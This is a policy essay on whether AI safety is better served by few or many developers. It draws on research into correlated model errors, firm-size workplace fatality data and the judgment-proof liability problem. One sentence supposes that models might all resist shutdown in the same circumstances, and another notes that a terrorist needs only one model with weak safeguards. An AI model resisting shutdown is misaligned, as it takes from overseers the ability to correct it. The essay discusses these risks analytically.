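Competitors can check each other too. Forethought suggests that rivals might examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, or make safer products because customers want them. That last incentive depends on what customers can see. They can tell when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but not whether its developer could stop a spy from stealing the model.

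### Why independence matters

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same model, or very similar ones, by many people who would otherwise have made separate decisions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a 2021 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared scoring method can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than less accurate, independent judgements would.

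For example, suppose two firms rank the same job applicants with the same algorithm. If the algorithm underrates someone, both firms miss that person. If one firm instead uses its own, slightly less accurate method, it may notice an applicant the other overlooked. Each firm has a reason to choose the more accurate algorithm, but if both use it, they lose the benefit of a second opinion.

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues measured how often different systems reject the same people, a pattern they called outcome homogenization. They were especially interested in systems built from shared parts, such as the same pre-trained model.

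The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose ten developers each serve a tenth of all users, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that affects all its users. The table compares independent failures with a flaw that all ten share.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users affected per year | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
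| Chance that at least half of users are affected | about 1 in 40 million | 1% |
| Chance that all users are affected | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |

The average loss is the same, but one large failure is often worse than several small ones. If one AI supplier goes down, the hospitals using it may be able to switch to another, unless every supplier is down. If damage grows with the square of the share of users affected, the shared flaw is on average about nine times as harmful as independent failures.

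A small shared risk removes most of this advantage. Suppose a tenth of each developer's 1% risk comes from a common cause. The chance of everyone failing at once is then about 0.1%, and adding more developers exposed to the same cause does not lower it. Knowing the number of developers therefore helps little in estimating the risk of a very large failure unless one also knows what they share.

### How often models make the same mistakes

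*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a set of 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

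The second set also included data on whether models shared a basic design, which raised agreement by about 8 percentage points. Having the same developer raised it by about 7 points on that set but only 2 on the first. Most of the agreement was therefore between models from different companies, which is evidence against the idea that more companies will mean more variety.

More accurate models also agreed with each other more often when they were wrong, even if they had different developers and designs. They may be converging on the same way of answering. But accurate models are wrong mainly on hard questions, and perhaps on questions where the answer key is wrong, so some of this agreement would arise even if the models had nothing in common.

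A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Anyone who measured diversity by counting companies would have treated them as independent.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so shared mistakes do not explain the whole difference.

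AI models also make similar errors when forecasting real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to an earlier study that the paper cites.

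The value of a second or third opinion depends on this correlation. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical squared error by

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasts reduces the squared error by 53%. At a correlation of 0.77, it reduces the error by only 15%, and no number of forecasters could reduce it by more than 23%.

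The comparison with people may exaggerate the problem. When something unexpected happens, sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction, so their errors can be correlated even if they share no flaw. The human figures also come from a different study. A fair test would give people and models the same questions.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and several Claude models, gave a weaker result. All four models got six of the 46 difficult science questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, but the overlap was not statistically significant in a comparison based on 12 such questions.

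These measures also differ in which questions they count. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts every question that at least one model got wrong. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, including 10 that both get wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10. The first method gives 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the second gives 6 out of 30, or 20%. The second is more useful for deciding whether one model could catch another's mistakes, because it includes the questions that only one model got wrong.

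### Shared flaws or hard questions

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) pose the most serious challenge to these results. They point out that two models can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. Raghavan helped start research on algorithmic monoculture, and Garg also worked on the 2025 measurements.

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the other half each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but both are wrong on 8% of questions, twice as many as before, even though the models share no flaw.

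Jo and colleagues used the same two sources of questions as Kim and colleagues and estimated how hard each question was. Much of the apparent excess agreement between models then disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues then showed that their own correction could hide a real problem. It measures a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong, so questions that all the models miss because of a shared blind spot just look hard. When OpenAI's models were compared only with each other, they seemed almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The connection appeared when the researchers included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues do not claim to know whether leading models have little in common beyond getting the same hard questions wrong, or have so much in common that the test cannot detect it.

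The reason models fail together matters for policy, even if it makes little difference to someone harmed when they all fail. If they fail together because they learned from the same data, developers who used different data would reduce the risk. If they do so because the problem is hard, adding developers would help much less.

All of these measurements also concern exam questions, forecasts and job applications, so they are weak evidence about whether the same trick would defeat several developers' safeguards, or whether their models would all resist shutdown in the same circumstances. The models in the 2025 study are much less capable than today's best models.

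The results still weaken one proposal for a more varied industry. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues for replacing a few general-purpose models with thousands of specialised ones. Software would send each request to a suitable model, and other models would judge quality. Several of the paper's authors work at Martian, which sells software for choosing between models.

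Quirke and colleagues appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent judges is more reliable than any one of them, provided each is right more often than not. With three independent models that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. Kim and colleagues found that models used to grade other models overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

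### Shared suppliers

Developers can fail together even if their models are quite different. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky worry mainly about electricity, transport and other essential services that increasingly rely on AI. They say several large outages have already shown the danger of depending on a handful of cloud companies. AI also needs electricity and communications, so a power cut could disable AI systems that the power company needs to restore service.

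Ten developers that rent computers from the same cloud company, or adapt the same open-weight model, are therefore closer to the right-hand column of the table than the left. They could fail together, as banks can when they hold the same risky assets. Small developers may be more exposed to this risk because few of them can afford their own data centres or train a large model from scratch. Those that train on a leading model's answers may also copy its mistakes. A market of many small developers could have less real variety than one with five large companies that use their own data and chips.

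### When one failure is enough

Variety among developers protects people only if the developers that do not fail can limit the damage from one that does. For example, users can switch chatbots if theirs starts giving dangerous medical advice. But if a model helps someone release a deadly virus, the existence of safer models does not undo the harm.

For that kind of harm, independence increases the risk. A terrorist can try all ten developers' models and needs only one with weak safeguards. With the same numbers as in the table, the chance of finding one is 9.6% if the safeguards fail independently, but 1% if all ten developers share safeguards. The unilateralist's curse works similarly.

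### Preparing society for failures

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the terrorist's advantage. They expect dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do, so they want society to get better at withstanding them, which they call resilience. They and Bommasani founded a research organisation in November 2026 to work on this and related questions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and says it "must become central".

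*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a fuller version of the argument. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They argue that AI has no equivalent obstacle, because the main methods are widely known and other developers can match the best models within months. A policy that relies on limiting AI to a few developers could therefore fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

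Some people who favour having many developers would rather put defences in many places. A person who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would work whichever model gave the advice, or if the person used no AI. For computer security, they recommend using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report such weaknesses.

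Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the internet. Self-replicating programs called worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better browsers, automated testing and faster updates, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Automatic tools also helped defenders by finding software flaws much faster than people could. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, that many hospitals and small agencies are poorly protected today, and that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

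Much of this programme could work with only a few developers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. The policies in three of them, such as better early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, are meant to help however AI develops. The fourth group includes competition and open-weight releases, which they think would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For now, they recommend pursuing the policies in this group cautiously and being ready to change course.

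The worms also illustrate the case for competition, because many of them spread through Microsoft Windows, which most computers ran. A flaw in a widely used AI model could likewise expose every product built on it. If products used several different models, an attacker would have to find a flaw in each, unless the models shared the same flaw.

Resilience also works better when defenders can act before attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan think defenders usually have the advantage in computer security because they know their own systems better. But that knowledge would not have protected Firefox users from GLM-5.3's attacks, which were ready before the fixes arrived. Defenders also have to deliver updates quickly, which is harder for a hospital with old equipment than for a browser company.

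## Whether smaller firms have more workplace accidents

Both cases depend on guesses about how careful small developers are, and there have been too few serious AI accidents to check those guesses. Workplace deaths are easier to study because governments have recorded them by employer size for decades.

In *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), John Mendeloff and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, list several good reasons to expect small employers to be more dangerous. A large American firm pays lower accident insurance premiums if fewer of its workers get hurt. A small firm has too few accidents for an insurer to judge its record, so it pays roughly the industry average however careful it is. The safety regulator also fines small firms less. Small workplaces have less safety expertise too. In the early 1980s, 2% of sites with 8 to 99 workers employed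 safety staff, compared with 59% of sites with at least 500.

### Separating sites from firms

Most earlier research had compared establishments, which are single work sites. A site with eight workers may be a whole firm or one of a chain's thousand branches, so a high death rate at small sites does not prove that small firms are dangerous. RAND tried to separate the effect of firm size from the effect of site size.

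The researchers studied the 17,481 deaths in the files of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, for 1992 to 2001. For each death, an inspector had recorded how many people worked at the site and how many worked for the employer in total. The researchers calculated a death rate for each combination of site size and firm size, using census figures for the number of workers. They left out road crashes and assaults because OSHA seldom investigates them. They also left construction, with 6,739 deaths, out of the main comparisons, because builders move around, which makes it unclear what counts as their site.

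RAND found that, outside retail, sites with 1 to 19 workers had death rates 4 to 10 times those of the safest size class. In manufacturing, 8.13 of every 100,000 workers at the smallest sites died each year, compared with 1.10 at sites with 1,000 or more. At those rates, a hundred factories with ten workers each would together average one death about every 12 years, while a single factory with a thousand workers would average one about every 90 years.

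Small firms also had a higher worker death rate than large firms, at 7.06 against 1.30 in manufacturing. But small firms can only have small sites, so it is fairer to compare small sites owned by firms of different sizes. The table gives yearly deaths per 100,000 workers at sites with fewer than 20 workers.

| Sector | Firm has 1–19 workers | 20–49 | 100–249 | 500–999 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
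| Manufacturing | 6.87 | 33.14 | 21.35 | 22.24 | 7.71 |
| Transport and utilities | 5.09 | 17.66 | 16.02 | 12.07 | 6.82 |
| Services | 0.81 | 3.11 | 2.98 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
| Wholesale | 1.47 | 4.27 | 2.70 | 1.77 | 0.96 |
| Retail | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.22 |

In manufacturing, a small site was slightly more dangerous if it belonged to a very large firm than if it was the firm's only site. Site size therefore accounts for practically all of the difference in risk between small and large manufacturers. RAND concludes that firm size has little effect among sites of the same size, and that the smallest sites are usually safest when they belong to the smallest firms. This is less true in wholesale and retail, where the largest firms' small sites were safer than independent ones, by about a third in wholesale and a half in retail.

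At larger sites, the smallest firms had the highest death rates, though the differences were modest. Factories with 100 to 249 workers had a death rate of 2.30 if they belonged to a firm in the same size class and 1.42 if they belonged to a firm with at least 1,000 workers.

These results weaken the argument that large AI developers are safer because they can spread the cost of safety work over more customers. Large manufacturers can spread the cost of safety experts over all their sites, yet their small sites were no safer than independent ones. RAND suggests that the difficulty of coordinating many sites may cancel out the savings.

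### Do owners make small firms safer?

In manufacturing, firms with fewer than 20 workers had nearly three times the sector's average death rate of 2.32. They were safe only compared with small sites belonging to mid-sized firms. RAND's announcement of the study (2006) therefore went too far in calling small workplaces that are a business's only location "among the safest places to work".

The researchers guess that the owner of a small firm is often on site. Mendeloff said it seemed plausible that "an on-site owner might feel more responsibility" for preventing injuries than a hired manager would. At a site with eight workers, one conscientious person can also make a large difference. But the researchers admit they had no earlier evidence for this, and OSHA's files do not record whether an owner was present.

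Part of the pattern could instead come from how the study matched deaths to workers. Suppose a firm with 40 workers sends five of them out on a job and one dies. The inspector may record a site with five workers, while the census counts all 40 at the firm's main address. The death then raises the rate for small sites, but the five workers are missing from the total number of workers at small sites. This cannot happen to a firm with fewer than 20 workers, because its deaths and workers fall in the smallest size class either way.

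In construction, the mismatch is large enough to produce a rate of 1,507 deaths per 100,000 workers at the small sites of firms with 20 to 49 workers, so RAND does not trust its construction rates. RAND considers the problem minor for fixed workplaces, but some loggers and repair crews also travel.

A second analysis by RAND is reassuring on this point. It covered manufacturing from 1984 to 1995 and took both the number of workers and the number of deaths from OSHA's files. Small sites owned by firms with at least 1,000 workers had almost six times the death risk of small independent sites. The analysis also adjusted for rural location and trade unions, neither of which changed the effect of size much. It found single-site firms safer among larger sites too, which disagrees with the first analysis.

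### Broken rules and riskier work

Small sites might have more deaths because they break more safety rules. In states where OSHA enforces the rules itself, inspectors cited serious violations in 72% of deaths at the smallest manufacturing sites and 54% of deaths at the largest. In states with their own inspectors, the smallest sites had the lower share, 60% compared with 67%.

Even so, the smallest sites had roughly 5 or 6 deaths linked to violations per 100,000 workers a year, compared with less than 1 at the largest sites, because their overall death rates were so much higher. Deaths without a cited violation were also at least four times as common at the smallest sites, so broken rules are probably only part of the explanation. A citation does not prove that the worker would have lived if the employer had followed the rule.

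The most serious doubt about the study is whether small sites are more dangerous because they are small or because they do more dangerous work. Logging, for example, is very dangerous and done in small groups, and the official statistics count it as manufacturing. Without logging, the death rate for manufacturers with fewer than 20 workers falls from 6.87 to 3.34.

RAND checked 29 narrower industries and found the highest rate at the smallest sites in 21 of them. The differences were smaller than in the broad sectors but could still be large, as in shipbuilding, where the smallest sites had a rate of 119 and the largest had 8. Narrow categories don't settle the question either. The researchers point out that a steel mill with 50 workers hardly does the same work as one with 1,000. A large firm may also prefer to leave its most dangerous jobs to small contractors.

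Other weaknesses matter less. Even excluding road crashes and assaults, OSHA's files contain about 63% as many deaths as a fuller national count. The employment figures are for March, when the smallest sites have perhaps 15% fewer workers than in summer, but that difference is too small to explain rates several times as high. The largest size class groups firms with 1,000 workers with firms that have 100,000, so the study provides little evidence about giant firms.

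### Why small sites report fewer injuries

Official injury statistics seem to contradict all this. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injury and illness rates by establishment size* (2025), private American employers reported 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2023. Sites with 1 to 10 workers reported only 1.0, the lowest rate of any size class. The rate was 2.1 at sites with 11 to 49 workers, 3.1 at those with 50 to 249, and a little lower at larger ones. RAND's different size classes do not explain the contradiction, since RAND found the highest death rates at sites with fewer than five workers.

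The contradiction follows a pattern in which small sites look worse the more serious the injury. California requires employers to report most injuries that put a worker in hospital for more than a day. The table, from RAND's analysis of 1992 to 2001, shows the share of the state's workers, hospital cases and deaths at sites with 1 to 19 workers.

| Sector | Workers | Hospital cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
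| Manufacturing | 11% | 18% | 32% |
| Transport and utilities | 16% | 26% | 41% |
| Services | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Retail | 33% | 44% | 63% |
| Wholesale | 33% | 27% | 40% |

Australian insurance records show the same pattern. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* covers 15 years and reports that small businesses had 16.6% of injury claims but 42.8% of deaths, while large ones had 51.9% of claims and 21.6% of deaths.

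One possible reason is that small sites have deadlier kinds of accident, such as electric shocks. RAND tested this and found that extra electrocutions could add only about 0.1 to a death rate of 4.0.

The more likely reason for small employers' low reported injury rates is that they leave many injuries unreported. Oleinick, Gluck and Guire (1995), in *Establishment size and risk of occupational injury*, checked whether small sites in Michigan had safer workers, different injuries or lower staff turnover, and none of these explained the low rates. If small sites had the same injury rate as mid-sized ones, the state's 1986 survey could have missed as many as 54,000 injuries. The researchers also noted that reported injuries at large companies rose markedly after the government imposed heavy fines for poor record-keeping.

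CPWR, an American research centre for construction safety, estimates that small construction employers fail to report roughly half of the injuries that keep a worker off work. If that were true of all small sites, their real injury rate in 2023 would be about 2.0 per 100 workers, which is still below average. To match the 3.1 at mid-sized sites, they would have to leave about two-thirds of their injuries unreported. Under-reporting probably explains much of the gap, but it may not explain all of it.

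Deaths are a better measure than injuries because they are much harder to hide. An employer can send someone with a sprained wrist home and write nothing down, but a death involves doctors and relatives, and the employer must legally report it to OSHA within hours. Some small employers probably still fail to report deaths, in which case small sites are even more dangerous than RAND found.

AI incident reports probably undercount incidents at small developers, just as injury statistics undercount injuries at small firms. A small developer with nobody looking for misuse will find little of it, and journalists and researchers pay more attention to the leading companies. A short list of known incidents is therefore poor evidence that a small developer is safe.

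### Recent figures from construction

*Risk & Insurance's Small Construction Firms Account for Half of Industry Fatalities* (2026) summarises figures for American construction that CPWR published in April 2026. Sites with fewer than 20 workers had about half of the deaths but 36.5% of the workers on payrolls, so a worker there was roughly 1.8 times as likely to die as one at a larger site. Reported injury rates were also higher at smaller sites. In 2024, sites with up to 10 workers had 0.8 injuries requiring time off per 100 workers, those with 11 to 49 had 1.2, and those with 1,000 or more had 0.4.

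The headline refers to small firms, but the figures are for establishments, and in construction that distinction can change the answer. When RAND grouped construction deaths by the number of people at the site, the death rate in the smallest group was 14 times that in the largest. When it grouped them by firm size, using national employment figures for firms, the rate in the smallest group was less than twice that in the largest, and rates differed little among firms with fewer than 1,000 workers.

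Small contractors may still be less well organised. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2018) note in *Fatal Injuries among Small Construction Establishments* that small sites lag behind larger ones in safety management.

Large firms can also look safer simply because more of their staff work in offices. *Enterprise size and risk of hospital treated injuries among manual construction workers*, a Danish study, avoided this problem by covering only manual workers. It used hospital records so that employers could not affect the numbers. It found higher injury rates in larger firms, although the records did not distinguish injuries at work from those at home.

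### New Zealand's insurance records

New Zealand has unusually good data because a public insurer covers everyone's injuries and health professionals submit the claims. *Safety in numbers* (Poland, 2017) linked these claims to tax records of how many people each firm employed. The table shows the average number of serious claims per 1,000 workers per year over the period to early 2015. A serious claim is one where the insurer paid for more than treatment, such as lost wages.

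| Firm size | All industries | Manufacturing | Construction | Farming, forestry and fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 workers | 10.7 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| 6–19 | 11.0 | 17.9 | 27.6 | 20.8 |
| 20–49 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 32.3 | 20.1 |
| 50–249 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 27.9 | 19.1 |
| 250 or more | 12.1 | 28.2 | 17.0 | 17.7 |

Overall, firm size made little difference to accident rates. In manufacturing, large firms had more than twice the rate of the smallest, while in construction mid-sized firms had the highest rate. Larger firms had the highest rates at the start of the period but improved faster, and by the end the rates were nearly equal across all sizes.

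Polish data show no sign that small firms under-report accidents more than large ones. Among people who told a government survey that they had been hurt at work, 27% of those at firms with fewer than 20 workers had no insurance claim, compared with 30% at firms with 250 or more. This comparison would miss workers who also didn't report their injuries in the survey. Still, accidents at small firms may be under-reported much less when the employer does not do the reporting.

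The New Zealand results fit RAND's finding that the size of the owner matters little, but they cannot confirm it because the study had no data on individual sites and so counted a large chain's small branches as part of a large firm. The claims are also mostly for non-fatal injuries, while RAND's figures suggest that small workplaces look worst on deaths.

A separate survey of New Zealand employers found that large and small firms manage safety differently. Of firms with 100 or more workers, 55% strongly agreed that regular safety audits were normal for them, compared with 19% of firms with up to five workers. But half of the smallest firms strongly agreed that workers were always involved in decisions about their own safety, compared with 30% of the largest. Owners usually answered for the smallest firms and safety managers for the largest, and the owners may have rated their own firms too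 favorably.

### Young firms

Small firms tend to be young, so inexperience could explain some of the apparent effect of size. Poland suggests studying the age of firms, but neither Poland nor RAND measured it. RAND does mention that age could matter because a new firm, like a small one, has no accident record for an insurer to reward.

Evidence about new workers is only a rough substitute for evidence about new firms. In the South Australian records, there were 69 deaths per 100,000 claims among new workers and 51 among other workers, a difference that could be due to chance. It is unclear whether firms become safer as they get older or only as they grow.

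The distinction between a firm's size and its age matters for AI because some of the largest developers are young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. If inexperience is the main danger, rules that exempt small developers or cover only large ones would use the wrong criterion.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is to separate the size of an operation from the size of its owner. OSHA's rules use both, exempting sites with fewer than 11 workers from routine inspections and lowering fines according to the size of the firm. Lawmakers face a similar choice between basing AI rules on the size of the model and basing them on the size of the company. A threshold based on training compute covers large models regardless of who develops them, while one based on revenue covers large companies, perhaps including their small models.

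RAND's results suggest that a company's size is a poor guide to how much care it gives a particular operation. A big developer may put its best safety staff on its flagship model and neglect a minor one. If small sites of mid-sized firms are the most dangerous, the closest parallel in AI might be a small department that trains models, far from senior managers, in a company whose main business is something else. This is speculation, but a rule based only on company size would do little to test it.

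Small work sites have more deaths per worker than large ones, but a small AI model is usually less capable than a large one and so can do less damage. RAND's figures are therefore not evidence that the smallest models need the strictest rules.

Workplace accidents also differ from AI harms in who the victims are. Workplace accidents mostly kill a firm's own staff, who can complain, ask for more pay or leave, and whom the owner of a small firm knows personally. AI harms fall largely on outsiders, so an owner's concern for staff would do less to prevent them.

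About 84% of the deaths in OSHA's files happened in accidents that killed one person. Death rates from such accidents are reasonable evidence of how careful firms are day to day, but weak evidence of which firms would prevent a rare disaster that could kill thousands.

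## Whether firms that cannot pay for harm take less care

A court can take from a firm only what the firm owns. If a small developer's model caused a disaster, the developer might go bankrupt after paying for a tiny share of the damage, and its owners would know this in advance. This gives small firms a reason to take less care than equally competent large ones. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and researchers have looked for it in chemical plants and oil fields.

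### How limited assets reduce care

The Harvard economist Shavell gave the problem its standard analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which considers people and firms that might cause more harm than they could pay for.

Suppose an accident would do 1,000 units of harm, and a precaution costing 5 would cut its chance from 10% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from 100 to 10. A firm that is liable for the full harm and able to pay for it would take the precaution, because spending 5 saves it 90. A firm with assets of 50 can lose at most 50, so the precaution cuts its expected loss only from 5 to 0.5. That saving of 4.5 is less than the precaution costs, so the firm is better off financially without it.

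In general, a firm with assets A gains from a precaution costing c if

c < (fall in the chance of an accident) × (the smaller of A and the harm)

Society gains from the precaution if its cost, c, is less than the whole harm multiplied by the fall in the chance of that harm. In the example, the precaution pays for itself once a firm has assets of about 56, less than 6% of the harm. If the precaution cost 45, the firm would need assets of 500. Poor firms therefore have a reason to buy cheap precautions but not expensive ones.

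Later theorists found a case in which such a firm takes too much care. Suppose a firm has assets of 900, the harm is still 1,000, and a precaution costing 320 cuts the chance of an accident from 50% to 20%. The precaution prevents only 300 of expected harm, so society would be better off without it. But the firm keeps 450 on average if it does nothing (50% of 900) and 464 if it takes the precaution (80% of the remaining 580). The firm gains from the precaution because, in an accident, it would have lost the 320 anyway.

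van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, trace this result to a 1990 paper by Randolph Beard and argue that it depends on owners leaving spare cash in a firm that may go bankrupt. Sensible owners would pay themselves the cash as dividends, and any money spent on care would then come out of their own pockets. AI start-ups do hold a lot of investors' cash, so this reply may fit them poorly. But the effect is tiny when accidents are unlikely. In the first example, it lowers the assets a firm needs from 55.6 to 55.

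A dominant firm faces little competition and earns more, so it has more to lose and takes more care. But in the same paper, van ’t Veld and colleagues show that market power never solves the whole problem. In their model, a firm is rich enough to take full care only if it charges more than is best for society.

### Leaving dangerous work to small firms

A large company can also respond to the threat of lawsuits by letting a smaller one do the dangerous work. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The American government fined the small company $3.8 million, but by then it was worth only $32, according to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999).

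Oil shippers reacted similarly to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which in effect removed the dollar limits on their liability for spills in American waters. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to bear the risk of being sued, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies with one ship each. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, though some of that rise may have come before the law.

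*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. Ringleb and Wiggins studied diseases that appear many years after a worker's exposure to a dangerous substance, which gives a company time to move its assets out of reach. Potential payments to sick workers had risen sharply in the early 1970s. They found that between 1967 and 1980, substantially more small firms entered industries where more workers were exposed to known or suspected carcinogens. They concluded that large companies were shedding their most hazardous tasks.

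Small firms might also have entered these industries without help from large ones. If a small firm can escape part of the cost of an accident through bankruptcy, it can charge less than a rival that would have to pay in full. In van 't Veld and colleagues' model, this advantage drives out every firm except the smallest if large firms are no better at producing or at preventing accidents.

Large firms have the advantage instead if a firm's total number of accidents does not rise with its size, because they can spread the same expected cost over more output. Theft of an AI model may roughly fit this case, but harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users. The threat of lawsuits could therefore push the AI industry towards large developers for some harms and small ones for others.

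### Chemical spills

Differences between American states' laws let economists test whether small firms respond less to the threat of paying. Under strict liability, a polluter pays for the clean-up however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1987, 27 states applied strict liability to hazardous waste sites under their own clean-up laws, and by 1995, 40 did.

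*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared the number of spills each state reported in those years, adjusting for the number of factories and mines, among other factors. States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than the others, although the law was meant to reduce spills.

Small plants, which Alberini and Austin defined as those with fewer than 20 workers, were part of the explanation. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small plants was associated with about 1.1% more acid spills and 1.6% more chlorine spills, while having more large plants was not associated with more spills. In states with a negligence rule, acid spills rose with the number of large plants. This difference suggests that small plants did not spill more only because they lacked safety experts, since that should matter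 equally under either rule. The results were weaker for other chemicals. For ammonia, the difference between the two groups of states was not statistically significant, and for some solvents, strict liability made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for the mix of industries.

This comparison can mislead because states with many bad spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, a problem the 1999 paper addressed. A simple comparison suggested that strict liability more than doubled the number of people injured in spills. When Alberini and Austin also modelled each state's choice of law, strict liability appeared to reduce injuries. Among states that had adopted it, injuries were about 10% lower after five years.

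Under strict liability, 1% more small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large plants had no clear association with injuries. Under a negligence rule, 1% more large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. This roughly matches the judgment-proof theory, which predicts that the law makes large firms more careful but has less effect on small ones.

It is less clear whether large firms had handed their dangerous work to small ones. The 1999 paper favours that explanation and calls the practice widespread. But in the 1998 paper, Alberini and Austin pointed out that small plants made up about the same share of all plants under both types of law, and that their share rose only from 67% to 70% while many states were adopting strict liability. Both papers also used state totals, which do not show who caused each spill or what the polluter owned. As with workplace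 deaths, a plant with ten workers may belong to a very large company.

### What happened when Texas drillers had to buy cover

The most convincing evidence comes from Texas, where a June 2001 law made oil and gas companies guarantee that they could pay for environmental damage. Each company had to post a bond, usually by paying an insurer to promise the money, when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used the state's records to measure the law's effect.

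Many small companies left the industry. The table gives the percentage of established companies that left in each 12-month period starting in March. The figures are from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

| Size of company | 2001 | 2002 (bond required) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
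| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Safety improved at the same time. Across the state, violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24% per lease (an area where a company has the right to drill). Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. The total number of unplugged wells left behind by companies that went out of business fell from about 16 a month to about 3.

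The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the rule noticeably reduced violations among small drillers but hardly changed them among large ones. Insurers based prices partly on a company's safety record and ability to pay. Violations fell partly because companies improved their practices and partly because the companies with the worst records left. Most of the production of those that left moved to larger companies with better records.

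The state, not the companies, had chosen the month each licence came up for renewal, so Boomhower could compare small companies that already had a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet. Having to post a bond cut the output of the smallest 80% of companies by about 5%. Output did not drop like this at licence renewal in other years.

The evidence on safety is weaker because it compares the whole state before and after the law, and other things could have changed over that time. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank from 66% to 51%. Boomhower also checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced in those two years and found that they were mainly procedural.

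These companies were much smaller than most AI developers. A fifth of them earned less than about $27,000 a year, and four-fifths earned less than about $1.05 million. But the theory concerns the ratio of a firm's assets to the harm it can do, and that ratio could be lower for a well-funded AI start-up than for a Texas company with two wells.

### Selling old wells to poorer owners

A bond has to be large enough to cover the eventual cost. An oil company must plug a well at the end of its life to stop it leaking, and plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. A well that earns very little may therefore lose money for a company that expects to pay for plugging, but still be worth buying for one that expects to go bankrupt first.

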